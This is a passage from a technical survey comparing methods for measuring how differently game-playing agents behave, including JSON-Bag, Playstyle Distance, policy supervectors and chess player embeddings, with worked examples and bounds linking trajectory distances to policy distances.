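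Logs that record only occasional steps can make different agents look more alike than they are. In the same study, pairs of algorithms that reach the same result by different steps, mostly sorting methods, had an average similarity of 0.46 on full records. This rose to as much as 0.74 when the records kept only occasional steps. Pairs with the same behaviour stayed at 1.

### JSON-Bag

Most of these measures need a list of moves, and many also need someone to decide how similar two moves are. Nguyen and colleagues designed JSON-Bag to work directly from the data a game program stores about each state. JSON is a common text format that holds data as named fields and lists, and many games can save their states in it with little extra code.

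The first step is to turn each state into tokens. Each value becomes one token, made by joining the names of the fields that lead to it and then the value itself. For example, suppose a game of 7 Wonders, which is about building civilisations, is in its second age and two players each have two wood. The state then produces the token "currentAge.2" once and "playerResources.Wood.2" twice.

An *ordered* version adds each item's position in its list, which gives "playerResources[0].Wood.2" and "playerResources[1].Wood.2". This preserves who owns what, which the *unordered* version loses. But order can also be meaningless. If a program stores a hand of cards as a list, the ordered version turns the same card into different tokens depending on its position. After preliminary tests, Nguyen and colleagues chose unordered tokens for 7 Wonders and two other card games, ordered tokens for Connect4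 and Dots and Boxes, and both for Can't Stop.

The next step is to count how often each token appears across all the states of a game and divide each count by the total, which gives a probability distribution over tokens for that game. To represent an agent, Nguyen and colleagues average the distributions of all its games into a *prototype*. The distance between two agents is the Jensen-Shannon distance between their prototypes.

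For a small example, suppose a Can't Stop log records only the space on which one player's marker stands after each turn. A cautious player and a bold player each play two short games:

| Record | Space 1 | Space 2 | Space 3 | Space 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, game 1 (1, 1, 2, 3) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cautious, game 2 (1, 2, 2, 3) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Cautious prototype** | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
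| Bold, game 1 (2, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bold, game 2 (3, 3, 4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Bold prototype** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average of the two prototypes is (0.1875, 0.3125, 0.25, 0.25). The cautious prototype diverges from it by 0.47 bits and the bold one by 0.42. The mean of these is 0.45, and its square root gives a distance of 0.67.

A prototype gives every game equal weight, regardless of length. Adding up the raw counts first, as *COGENT* does with computer actions, would give longer games more weight. In the example, this would change the bold player's shares to 0, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5, and the distance to 0.69. Nguyen and colleagues describe the prototype as the maximum-likelihood estimate of an agent's token distribution, but that estimate comes from the pooled counts. The two are guaranteed to match only if all the games contain the same number of tokens.

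### What a bag of tokens loses

A bag does not store the order of the states, but it keeps some information about time. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a poker player who holds a certain card from the start. That card appears in more states, and so has a larger share of the bag, than if the player had drawn it near the end.

The comparison ignores how close two tokens' values are. If the bold player in the example had reached space 10 instead of space 4, the distance would still be 0.67. Nguyen and colleagues noticed the same problem with the number of turns, because "turnCount.8" and "turnCount.12" are treated as no more alike than any other two tokens. In Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines on a grid to complete squares, the turn count alone identified the agents better than the whole bag did.

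Logging every turn reduces this problem, because a 12-turn game also contains the tokens for turns 1 to 8. If the bags held only turn tokens, an 8-turn game would be at distance 0.24 from a 9-turn game and 0.44 from a 12-turn game. In a real bag, turn tokens are only a few among many.

Counting each token separately treats "turnCount.8" and "turnCount.12" as unrelated. Nguyen and Perez-Liebana (2026), in *Game-Agnostic Value Functions through Automatic JSON Feature Extraction*, partly fix this by also counting a token that ends in a positive whole number n as n copies of the same token without the number. "turnCount.8" then adds eight copies of "turnCount", and "turnCount.12" adds twelve. The drawback is that large numbers shrink the share of everything else in the bag, since a score of 50 adds 50 copies while a card adds one.

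A bag of tokens can also lose the positions of pieces on a grid. If a program stores the coordinates of each piece separately, pieces at (1, 1) and (2, 2) produce the same tokens as pieces at (1, 2) and (2, 1). Nguyen and colleagues suggest joining the coordinates into one token, which would fix this case. Even then, the bag would not show that four discs form a line, because that depends on a combination of tokens. Nguyen and Perez-Liebana met a similar difficulty in the card game Sea Salt and Paper, whose program does not store the value of a player's current hand. That value depends on the cards in combination, but their method handles each token separately.

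JSON-Bag also leaves out explicit actions. In Connect4, comparing consecutive states reveals the move, but a bag does not preserve their order. Two agents could make different choices and still have the same bag if their games pass through the same states equally often. The bag does record the effects of choices, which may be enough when different choices lead to different boards.

### Compression distance

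Another approach needs neither tokens nor a list of moves. A compression program such as gzip shortens a text by replacing repeated passages. If two records have a lot in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. With C for the compressed length and xy for the two records joined together, the *normalised compression distance* is:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

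If two logs compress to 10 and 12 kilobytes separately and to 15 together, their distance is 5/12, or 0.42. The survey *Measuring Diversity of Game Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists uses of this distance for comparing game levels. *Agent Spaces* (2021) describes an earlier method that applied the distance to agents by joining shortened versions of each agent's recorded runs.

Nguyen and colleagues tried compression distance on the raw JSON text before they settled on JSON-Bag. They report that it behaved inconsistently and sometimes failed for reasons they could not identify. One possible cause is that gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, and a full game log can be much longer.

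### Matching the starting conditions

All these measures also respond to differences that neither agent chose. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used time warping to group the records of an agent in a combat game. The records contained numerical summaries of the agent's situation instead of its moves. The two main groups corresponded to the two types of soldier the agent could start with.

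One solution is to compare only runs that began in the same way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, compared a robot's attempts only when the task and the environment conditions were the same. They used a *global alignment kernel*, which resembles time warping but adds up the similarity over every possible alignment instead of keeping only the best one:

G(t, u) = κ(t, u) × [G(t − 1, u) + G(t, u − 1) + G(t − 1, u − 1)]

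Here κ(t, u) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between step t of one run and step u of the other. Dividing the final value by the square root of the product of the two runs' self-similarities gives identical runs a score of 1.

As training continued, the robot's attempts became more alike overall, but the *successful* attempts became less alike. A single average over all attempts would have hidden the change among the successful ones. The choice of which attempts to compare therefore affects the result, even when their starts are matched.

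Matching is harder in games with dice or cards. Zhang and Lu note that fixing the random seed makes a comparison reproducible but may bias it, while taking many samples is more robust but requires more computation. A shared seed can give two card games the same shuffled deck, but once a player in one game draws an extra card, everyone who draws later gets different cards. JSON-Bag instead averages over hundreds of unmatched games per agent, so differences in luck tend to even out.

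## Comparing the states visited and the choices made in them

A log that holds both states and actions shows which states an agent reaches and what it does in each. The sequence and count measures above either mix the two or leave one out. Other methods treat states and actions separately, or use a neural network trained on many players' games to find whatever distinguishes the players.

### Where agents spend their time

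An agent's *state-visit distribution* is the share of time it spends in each state. When a state consists of continuous numbers, such as a position and a speed, exact repeats are rare. As a baseline, Kanervisto and colleagues divided the range of each number into ten equal bins and counted visits to each combination of bins. They measured the distance between two agents as the total variation between their shares of visits.

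Dividing states into bins works well when a state has few dimensions. With ten bins for each number, a pendulum described by three numbers has 1,000 combinations of bins, but a simulated two-legged walker described by 24 numbers has 10²⁴, and the program ran out of memory at 64 gigabytes.

Fitting a single normal distribution to each agent's states takes less computation, but it records only their average and spread. The distance is then the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions, which has an exact formula. However, a normal distribution has only one peak, so this distance can miss differences between agents whose states form several clusters. Suppose the state is a position on a line. One agent spends half its time at −2 and half at 2. Another spends three quarters of its time at 0 and an eighth each at −4 and 4. They never occupy the same position, so the total variation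 is 1. But both have an average position of 0 and a variance of 4, so their fitted distributions are identical and the distance is 0.

### Policy supervectors

A mixture of several normal distributions can have several peaks, but fitting a separate mixture to each agent makes comparison awkward. The divergence between two mixtures has no exact formula and takes a lot of sampling to estimate. The third component of one agent's mixture also need not correspond to the third component of another's. Kanervisto and colleagues borrowed a solution from speaker recognition, where researchers fit one mixture to many people's speech and then adjust it to each speaker. Applied to agents, the method has five steps:

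1. Pool the states from all the agents and fit one mixture with K components. Component k has a mean μₖ, a covariance Cₖ (its spread in each direction) and a weight wₖ.
2. For each state s that an agent visited, calculate the probability p(k | s) that it belongs to component k.
3. Add up these probabilities to get nₖ, the effective number of the agent's states that belong to component k. Use the same probabilities as weights to find the average of those states, Eₖ.
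4. Move the component's mean part of the way towards that average.
5. Join the K shifted means into one long list of numbers, the *policy supervector*.

The update in step 4 is:

μ̂ₖ = αₖEₖ + (1 − αₖ)μₖ, where αₖ = nₖ / (nₖ + r)

The constant r, called the relevance factor, sets how much data it takes to move a mean. An agent with exactly r states in a component moves its mean halfway. The distance between agents i and j is:

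d(i, j) = ½ Σₖ wₖ (μ̂ₖⁱ − μ̂ₖʲ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (μ̂ₖⁱ − μ̂ₖʲ)

If the state is a single number, each term is the component's weight times the squared difference between the two means, divided by the variance. The total is an upper bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two adjusted mixtures and, unlike the divergence, is symmetric. Its square root satisfies the triangle inequality, but the total itself can violate it because it sums squared differences.

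Suppose one component has a mean of 10 and r is also 10. An agent with 90 states there, averaging 12, moves the mean to 11.8. An agent with only 10 states there and the same average moves it from 10 to 11, and an agent with no states there leaves it at 10.

Pooling makes the estimate more stable in two ways. The components come from all the agents' data, so they change little when one agent plays a new batch of games. And when an agent has few states, its mean stays close to the shared mean instead of moving all the way to the average of those states. Kanervisto and colleagues think this is why supervectors gave more consistent distances than a single normal distribution when there were few games per agent.

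The drawback is that the amount of data affects the distance. The first two agents in the example have the same average in that region, but their adjusted means are 0.8 apart. If the second agent simply has a shorter log, this gap is an artefact, so the batches should be similar in size. The distance between two agents also depends on which other agents are in the pool, because adding a third agent changes the mixture.

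A more serious limitation is that the method adjusts only the means. Suppose two agents move the same way within each of two rooms, but one spends 90% of its time in the first room and the other spends 90% in the second. If each component covers one room, both agents have the same average position in each, so the distance between them is 0, even though the total variation distance between their state-visit distributions is 0.8. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that one can adjust the weights and covariances too, but the distance formula above is for mixtures that differ only in their means.

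They also adapted two neural methods. The first trains a network for each agent to distinguish its states from those of all the other agents. The distance between two agents is large if each agent's states are unusual for the other. The second trains a network to compress each game into a short vector. This can preserve the order of the states, which the other methods discard, but it was slow to train on long games.

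None of these measures needs the agents' actions, so they can compare agents with different sets of actions. The agents must still play in the same environment.

### Playstyle Distance

Comparing choices instead requires finding positions that both agents faced. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, developed a way to find them from recorded screens and actions. Two recordings of a video game may never contain exactly the same screen, because even a screen shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels with 16 levels of brightness has 16⁶⁴ possible images.

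They therefore trained a network to assign each observation, usually four consecutive screens, to one of about a million (2²⁰) discrete states. The network compresses the screens into a code and replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a short learned list. During training, one decoder reconstructs the screens from the code and another predicts the player's action, which makes the code more likely to keep details that matter for choices. When Lin later left out the action decoder in TORCS, a racing game, the number of states that two recordings had in common fell from about 188 to 1.4.

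*Playstyle Distance* keeps only the discrete states that appear at least t times in both recordings, with t usually set to 2. In each of these states, it compares how often the two agents took each action. It then averages the differences:

d(A, B) = ½ Σ [v_A(s) + v_B(s)] × ‖π̂_A(s) − π̂_B(s)‖

The sum runs over the shared states. v_A(s) is the share of A's visits to shared states that were visits to s, π̂_A(s) is the list of A's action frequencies in s, and the double bars give the Euclidean distance between the two agents' lists. This is the general formula for a policy distance, with frequencies from the log instead of the true probabilities.

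Suppose a log of Can't Stop distinguishes only two states, according to how much progress the player would lose on a failed roll:

| | Little at risk | Much at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | 8 visits, 2 stops | 2 visits, 2 stops |
| Player B | 5 visits, 0 stops | 5 visits, 1 stop |
| Distance between the choices | 0.35 | 1.13 |
| Weight in the average | 0.65 | 0.35 |

With much at risk, A's frequencies for (stop, roll) are (1, 0) and B's are (0.2, 0.8), so the distance is √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13. This distance has a weight of 0.35, the average of A's share of visits (0.2) and B's (0.5). The Playstyle Distance is 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 1.13, or 0.63.

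Giving both states equal weight would raise the distance to 0.74. Lin and colleagues also considered equal weights, but chose to weight by visits because that identified agents more accurately. Raising the threshold t to 3 would remove the second state, which A visited only twice, and reduce the distance to 0.35.

The threshold is there because sampling error is largest in states with few visits. If two players both decide by tossing a fair coin and each visits a state once, they would appear 1.41 apart half the time.

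Lin and colleagues call the per-state distance a Wasserstein distance. For continuous actions such as steering, they fit normal distributions and use a Wasserstein formula. For discrete actions, they use a Euclidean distance, which can make agents that vary their actions look more alike than they are. If two agents always take one action each, and those actions differ, the distance is 1.41, its maximum. If each agent instead chooses evenly among ten actions that the other never takes, the distance is only 0.45, even though the agents still never agree.

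### Coarse and fine states

The result also depends on how finely the encoder divides the observations, because coarse states group different positions together. If we merge the two states in the table, A stops on 4 of 10 visits and B on 1 of 10, and the distance falls from 0.63 to 0.42.

Merging states can also make identical policies look different. Suppose both players always roll with little at risk and always stop with much at risk, and visit the two states as often as in the table. With two separate states, the distance between their policies is 0. With one merged state, A stops on 2 of 10 visits and B on 5 of 10, so they appear to be 0.42 apart, entirely because they visited the two original states at different rates.

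Fine states avoid this but leave little or nothing to compare. In TORCS, the recordings had no screens in common, even after reduction to 8 by 8 pixels. Playstyle Distance is undefined when recordings have no states in common. Atari games have less randomness, so the same screens did recur.

In tests on TORCS, intermediate sizes, between 2¹⁶ and 2³² states, gave the best results. But the right size depends on the game and on which part of it is being compared. In a later study of Go, a division into 65,536 states was enough to tell players apart by their first ten moves. It did much worse on whole games, where it merged too many different boards.

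### Playstyle Similarity

In *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024) use several sets of states of different sizes at once instead of choosing one. For video games they used three. The coarsest puts every observation in the same state, the middle one has 2²⁰ states and the finest has at least 256⁶⁴. Any two recordings share the coarsest state, so a comparison is always possible. The finer states add detail wherever the recordings overlap.

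The next step converts the distance d in each shared state into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−d / d̄)

Here d̄ is the average distance over all the states and recordings in the comparison. A distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, the average distance gives 0.37, and twice the average gives 0.14. The same change in distance therefore affects the similarity more when the distance is small.

The justification for the exponential curve is the Weber-Fechner law from psychology, under which people become less sensitive to a given change as the overall magnitude grows. Lin and colleagues offer a proof that this curve is the only one that fits their assumptions. But they derive the exponential by inverting the Weber-Fechner law and applying it to similarity, so the proof is not independent evidence that people judge playing styles this way.

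The last change is a penalty for states that only one agent visited. *Playstyle Similarity* adds up the similarities in the shared states and divides by the number of states that *either* agent visited:

PS(A, B) = Σ exp(−d(s) / d̄) / (number of states visited by A, B or both)

In the Can't Stop example, if we take d̄ to be 0.74, the average of the two distances, the similarities are 0.62 and 0.22. Dividing their sum by two gives 0.42. If B also reached a third state that A never did, with even more progress at risk, the Playstyle Distance would still be 0.63, because it excludes that state. The Playstyle Similarity would fall to 0.28, because we would divide the same sum by three.

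The penalty is desirable if the agents chose to visit different states, since that is a real difference in style, but not if they ended up there because of the dice, the cards or the other players. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the same player rarely sees the same board twice after the opening, and the penalty made identification much less accurate.

Overlap in the states visited can also be useless as a sign of style. A gambler choosing repeatedly between slot machines is always in the same state, so any two gamblers overlap completely no matter how differently they choose.

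The penalty also makes the measure sensitive to the length of the logs. If one log contains 100 distinct states and the other 1,000, they share at most 100 states out of a combined total of at least 1,000, so their similarity cannot exceed 0.1. A state that an agent visited once counts as much as one it visited a thousand times.

Nothing in the calculation of the similarity is the chance of an event, although Lin and colleagues describe the similarity as a probability. Its absolute size is also hard to interpret. In TORCS, two batches of 512 decisions by the same driving program at the same settings had a similarity of only 0.075, compared with 0.034 for the least similar settings.

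This is a problem for any fixed cut-off. Lin and colleagues count a recorded game as new if its similarity to every earlier game is below 0.2. In the Atari game Space Invaders, this rule counted all 25 games from each of four training methods as different, even though each method supplied only five agents. Applied to the TORCS batches, the rule would count one driver as two.

A variant replaces the exponential with the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, Σ √(P(a)Q(a)), which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions and does not need d̄. One minus this coefficient is the squared Hellinger distance. The coefficient is not quite the likelihood that two players take the same action, although Lin and colleagues interpret it that way. For the stop-or-roll probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the coefficient is 0.6, but two players choosing independently would make the same choice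 only 18% of the time.

### Learned player embeddings

The methods so far need no information about who played each game beyond its batch. With games by thousands of known players, researchers can instead train a network to turn each game into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that games by the same player have similar embeddings.

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this for chess. Its network first turns each of a player's moves, represented by the boards before and after it, into 320 numbers, then combines the moves of a game into a vector of 512 numbers. The average of a player's game vectors, called the centroid, represents the player, much as a prototype does in JSON-Bag. The distance between two players is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their centroids, known as the cosine distance.

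Training uses batches of 20 games from each of 40 players. For each game vector y, the network receives a penalty, or loss:

L = −w cos(y, c_own) + log Σₖ exp(w cos(y, cₖ))

Here cₖ is the centroid of player k, c_own is the centroid of the player whose game it is, and w is a scale that the network learns. (The paper also adds a learned constant to every similarity, but it cancels out.) The centroid c_own excludes the game itself, because otherwise the game would be compared partly with itself. The loss is small when the game is much closer to its own player's centroid than to any other player's.

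This objective rewards telling players apart but gives little extra reward for separating them further. Suppose a batch has only two players, w is 10, and a game has a cosine of 0.9 with its own player's centroid. If its cosine with the other centroid is 0.7, the loss is 0.13. Lowering that cosine to 0.3 reduces the loss to 0.002. Lowering it again to −0.1 barely reduces the loss, although it moves the other player much further away. The formula also does not include how often two players would choose different moves in the same position.

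A small habit that reliably identifies a player can therefore count for more than a large difference in play that many players share. The objective would also push apart two accounts that belonged to the same person. Lin warns that poorly chosen pairs of examples can introduce differences unrelated to style. For example, if each player in a data set always used a different time limit, the network could separate players by the effects of the time limit.

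The chess embedding also mixes choices with positions, because its input includes the whole board. McIlroy-Young and colleagues removed the first 15 moves of every game to keep memorised openings from determining the embedding. Players with the same favourite opening move still ended up near each other, because openings lead to characteristic positions that last well beyond move 15.

In another test, they divided a single player's games as White into those that opened with the king's pawn (e4) and those that opened with the queen's pawn (d4). The centroids of the two groups were on average 0.27 apart, about as far as the centroids of different players. A distance of that size could therefore mean either that two batches of games come from different people or that one person used different openings in them.

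Players whose styles overlap are harder to tell apart. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of Masters* that researchers have so far managed to identify chess players from their behaviour only in large groups of amateurs. They instead studied ten grandmasters and trained a separate model to predict each one's moves.

Models of this kind let us estimate the distance between two policies more directly. If we have accurate models of players A and B, we can take the log probability that A's model gives to each of A's recorded moves and subtract the log probability that B's model gives to it. The average difference estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence from A's policy to B's over the positions that A reached. Frisoni and colleagues made a related comparison between how well each model predicted its own grandmaster's moves and how well it predicted the others'. That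 difference also depends on how predictable the other grandmasters are.

Training a full model for every player takes a lot of computation. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) uses one shared model for 47,864 chess players and another for 2,000 players of Rocket League, a football game played with cars. Each model has a set of small add-ons that modify its predictions, and each player has a *style vector* that determines how to mix them. For chess, the vector has 256 numbers. The models are trained to predict each player's moves, so a player's vector and the shared model together define a policy.

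However, Omi and colleagues measure the similarity of two players by the cosine between their style vectors, not by comparing the moves that the model predicts for them. This has the same problem as comparing network weights. In their description of the method, a softmax turns the vector into mixing proportions, and adding the same amount to every entry does not change the result. With two add-ons, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1) therefore produce the same policy, but the cosine between them is 0, the value for unrelated vectors.

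### Which of these is a policy distance

Playstyle Distance is the only one of the three main approaches that estimates a policy distance. The states it averages over are the discrete states that both agents visited, weighted by the average of their shares of visits. As the logs grow, the frequency of action a in a discrete state z approaches:

π̂_A(a | z) = Σ v_A(s | z) × π_A(a | s)

The sum runs over the positions s that the encoder assigns to z, and v_A(s | z) is the share of A's visits to z that were to position s. The estimate therefore matches A's policy only if A chooses the same way in all of these positions. The distance also leaves out every state that only one agent reached. Two chess players with different openings might share few states, and the distance would describe only those. Playstyle Similarity counts each unshared state as a complete disagreement, so it combines differences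 in the agents' choices with differences in the states they visit.

State-visit measures, including supervectors, estimate how differently two agents distribute their time over the states of the game. They do not compare the agents' choices in those states. Distance in the chess embedding has no fixed relation to differences in either states visited or choices made, because it reflects whatever helped the network recognise players.

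A researcher could use Omi and colleagues' models to estimate the policy distance between two players over any set of positions, including ones neither player reached. The estimate would be only as accurate as the models' predictions, which in chess matched the player's actual move between 45% and 69% of the time, depending on the player.

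## When trajectories must reflect policies and when they need not

If a log contains every state and action, an exact formula relates the difference between two agents' records to the difference between their policies. This relationship weakens as the log omits more information. If the log contains only states, agents with very different policies can produce identical records.

### The game's probabilities cancel

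The probability of a trajectory is a product of terms from the game, such as the dice, and terms from the agent's policy. When agents A and B play the same game, the game's terms are the same for both. They cancel when we divide one agent's probability for a given trajectory by the other's:

Pr_A(trajectory) / Pr_B(trajectory) = [π_A(a₀ | s₀) / π_B(a₀ | s₀)] × [π_A(a₁ | s₁) / π_B(a₁ | s₁)] × …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per decision. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from A's trajectories to B's is the average of that sum over A's games. In any one state, averaging the term over A's possible actions gives the divergence between the two policies in that state. So:

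KL(A's trajectories ‖ B's trajectories) = average over A's games of Σₜ KL(π_A(· | sₜ) ‖ π_B(· | sₜ))

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) use this identity in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* to study how a small model can learn to copy a larger one. If we divide both sides by the average number of decisions in A's games, the right-hand side becomes a policy distance. The per-state distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and each state is weighted by the share of A's visits that go to it.

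The simplified turn of Can't Stop gives a quick check of the identity. Players A and C differ only after the second roll, where A always stops and C stops with probability 0.6. The divergence is 0 in the first state and log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits, in the second. A visits each state once per turn, so the identity gives 0.74 bits in total. Calculating the divergence from the records gives the same answer, because A's turns are all alike and C plays such a turn 60% of the time.

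The divergence in the other direction is infinite because C sometimes rolls where A never would, and one such action in one reachable state is enough to make it infinite.

Player B's policy differs from A's only after the third roll, and neither player ever reaches that roll. The divergence between their trajectories is therefore 0 in both directions, and no number of recorded turns would reveal the difference.

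The identity sums over decisions, so small differences accumulate in long games. Two agents that differ by 0.02 bits per decision are 2 bits apart after 100 decisions. Their records can be easy to tell apart even though their policies are similar in every state.

The identity holds only if the states come from A's own games. Liu and colleagues construct a case with two candidate policies, one that imitates nearly as well as possible and one that imitates badly. The good policy would make a large error in a state that it rarely reaches but the bad policy often visits. Common training methods score both candidates on games that the current policy played. If training starts with the bad policy, the good one scores worse on those games, so the methods never choose it.

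To correct for this, they reweight each decision by the candidate's probability of reaching that point, divided by the probability for the policy that actually played. The game's probabilities cancel from this ratio too, so the calculation doesn't need them. But the ratio can be very large for positions that the playing policy rarely reaches, so they cap it at 1.

The same cancellation makes it possible to estimate a policy from records without knowing the odds of the dice. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable also makes the complete recorded games most probable. The game contributes the same constant for every candidate policy.

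### The game has to be the same

If the rules change between two batches, the game's terms no longer cancel, and even an unchanged policy produces different records. *B²OMD* (2026), a paper on learning when the rules are unknown, bounds this effect for a fixed policy. The squared Hellinger distance between the two sets of records is at most the sum, over the moves of a game, of the squared Hellinger distances between the two sets of next-state probabilities, averaged over games played under the first set of rules.

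Opponents count as part of the game here. If A and B face the same opponent, its moves cancel out of the divergence, as the dice do. If they face different opponents, the difference between those opponents adds to the divergence, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a difference between A and B.

In self-play, changing the agent also changes its opponents, because every seat holds a copy of the agent. The identity still holds, but its sum now covers the decisions made in all seats. Suppose two agents play Connect4 identically when they move first and differently when they move second. In self-play, the first player will soon face different positions in the two batches of games, because the second player replies differently. Someone who looked only at the first player's moves could wrongly conclude that the agents have different policies in that seat.

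The argument still holds when cards are hidden or players have memory, though the notation becomes more complicated. The per-state comparison then uses whatever information the player has when it decides, which may include the whole game so far.

### What happens when the log leaves things out

Most measures use a summary of each game, such as the list of states or the number of turns. Replacing games with summaries cannot increase the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the divergence between complete records equals the divergence between the summaries plus the average remaining divergence between games that share a summary, and that average is never negative. Total variation, Jensen-Shannon distance and Hellinger distance also cannot increase. The same guarantee does not apply to edit distance or time warping, which compare individual games rather than probability distributions.

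The rule applies to JSON-Bag, whose prototypes average the token shares of an agent's games. The argument here follows from the definitions, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report it. Suppose we pick one of the agent's games at random and then a token at random from that game. With unlimited data, the probability of picking a particular token equals its share of the agent's prototype. The second pick depends only on the game, not on who played it, so the token is a random summary of the game. The Jensen-Shannon distance between two agents' prototypes therefore cannot exceed the distance between their complete trajectory distributions.

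Giving every game equal weight is essential here. Suppose agent B always plays short games of 10 tokens. Agent A plays the same short games 99% of the time, but the other 1% of its games are long, each with 990 tokens that never occur in the short ones. The total variation distance between the agents' complete records is 0.01, and so is the distance between their prototypes. If we pooled the raw token counts instead, the long games would make up half of A's tokens and the distance would be 0.5.

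The bound also assumes unlimited data. With few games per agent, chance differences between the batches can push the measured distance above it.

A second inequality uses the difference between the policies to limit how much the records can differ. Suppose A and B play side by side with the same dice, and we link their random choices so that they agree as often as possible. Their records stay identical until the first disagreement. At each decision before then, the chance of disagreeing is the total variation between their policies in that state. So the total variation between the records is at most the expected sum of these distances over a game by A.

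The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the square of the distance and never exceeds total variation. A prototype distance of 0.5 therefore requires the per-state differences to add up to at least 0.25 over an average game. If that game has 50 decisions, the policies must differ by at least 0.005 per decision on average.

If the agents played the same game and there is plenty of data, a clearly positive prototype distance proves that their policies differ in states they reach, though it guarantees only a small difference. A prototype distance of 0 does not limit how much the policies can differ.

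### How often two agents ever disagree

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite too often to be practical, so researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert, often use the squared Hellinger distance between trajectories:

H² = 1 − Σ √(Pr_A(trajectory) × Pr_B(trajectory))

The sum runs over all possible trajectories, and the result lies between 0 and 1. (Foster and colleagues use a version twice as large, so the bounds below are converted.)

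The formula is simple to interpret when each agent always makes the same choice in a given state. If the two agents agree in every state along a trajectory, both produce it with the same probability, and the square root equals that probability. If they disagree anywhere along it, at least one of them never produces it, and the square root is 0. H² is therefore the probability that a game reaches a state where the agents disagree. A game with one disagreement counts the same as a game with fifty, because the records already differ after the first. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a game without any disagreement an *agreement trajectory*.

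There are far too many possible games to list, so Macuglia and colleagues instead track the probability of being in each state with no disagreement so far. They update these probabilities one move at a time.

They use the distance to rule out policies. In a small grid world, they fitted a policy to an expert's recorded games and measured its distance from a large set of random candidates. They kept only the candidates close enough to be the expert's policy, given the amount of data. This left 99.9% of the candidates after 10 recorded games, 29% after 80, and 8% after 1,000. Errors in the log can undo most of this narrowing. When they replaced each of the expert's recorded actions with a random one 20% of the time, 95% of the candidates remained even after 1,000 games.

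Foster and colleagues use a closely related quantity to compare scores: the probability that, in a game played by one agent, the other would choose a different action in at least one state. If every game's total score lies between 0 and R, the agents' average scores differ by at most R times this probability. For example, if scores run from 0 to 100 and the agents disagree at least once in 3% of games, their average scores differ by at most 3 points.

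This probability is the same whichever agent plays, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. For players A and C in Can't Stop, it is 0.4 on both A's turns and C's turns. The average disagreement per state can depend on which agent plays.

If at least one of the agents always makes the same choice in the same situation, the difference in average score is also at most 8R × H². This bound is looser than the first, but H² can itself be bounded using the number of recorded games, regardless of their length. Suppose an expert's policy is one of 1,000 candidates and we choose the candidate that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. After 200 games, H² between the chosen policy and the expert's is at most 0.05, with 95% probability.

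If both agents vary their choices, the bound on the score difference is weaker and grows with H instead of H². According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), bounds of this kind cannot be improved in general, because for any two policies some way of scoring the game makes the difference about that large. These bounds mean that agents with nearly the same trajectory distribution get similar average scores however we score the game. But similar scores don't imply similar trajectory distributions, since agents can get the same score by different routes.

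Sriraman and colleagues also show how noise can hide a difference between policies. If two agents differ only in a position reached after 50 correct moves, and both play those moves perfectly, the difference shows up in every game. If each move instead has a 10% chance of being a mistake that leads elsewhere, only about one game in 190 (0.9⁵⁰) reaches that position. In general, noise can shrink the distance between two agents' records by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the game.

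Querying the agents directly avoids this problem. If one agent plays without noise and we record what the noisy versions of both agents would do in each state it visits, the loss no longer grows with the length of the game. This requires that the noise is not much larger than the probability of even the rarest action the agents take, which is always true of agents that choose the same action every time they reach a given state.

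### Two rooms

The examples so far used complete records. A small game with 11 states shows how much the policy distance and the state-visit distance can differ. From a start state, the player chooses the left or right room, then visits each of that room's five states once before the game ends.

The first pair of agents differs only in the start state, where one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The total variation between their policies is 0.8 in that state and 0 in the other ten, so the average over all 11 states is 0.073. Their state visits differ much more. Each agent makes one sixth of its visits to the start state and the rest to the rooms, so the total variation between their state-visit distributions is 0.8 × 5/6, or 0.667.

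The two players in the second pair choose rooms in the same way but always take different actions from each other inside them. These actions don't affect which state comes next. The policy distance is 10/11, or 0.909, and the state-visit distance is 0.

| Measure | Agents that differ only at the start | Agents that differ only inside the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Policy distance, all 11 states equally | 0.073 | 0.909 |
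| Policy distance, states weighted by visits | 0.133 | 0.833 |
| Total variation between complete records | 0.8 | 1 |
| State-visit distance | 0.667 | 0 |

Policy distance and state-visit distance rank the pairs in opposite orders, even when the states are weighted by visits. A researcher who tested only pairs like these would find a negative correlation between the two distances.

The first pair's policy distance is small because averaging over states gives the choice of room no more weight than any other choice, even though that choice determines everything that follows. Larger rooms would make the mismatch worse. With 50 states in each room, the policy distance would fall to 0.008 and the state-visit distance would rise to 0.784.

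A single game is enough to tell the second pair of agents apart if the log includes actions, but no number of games is enough if it omits them. JSON-Bag therefore cannot distinguish these agents if the game program does not store the last action as part of the state.

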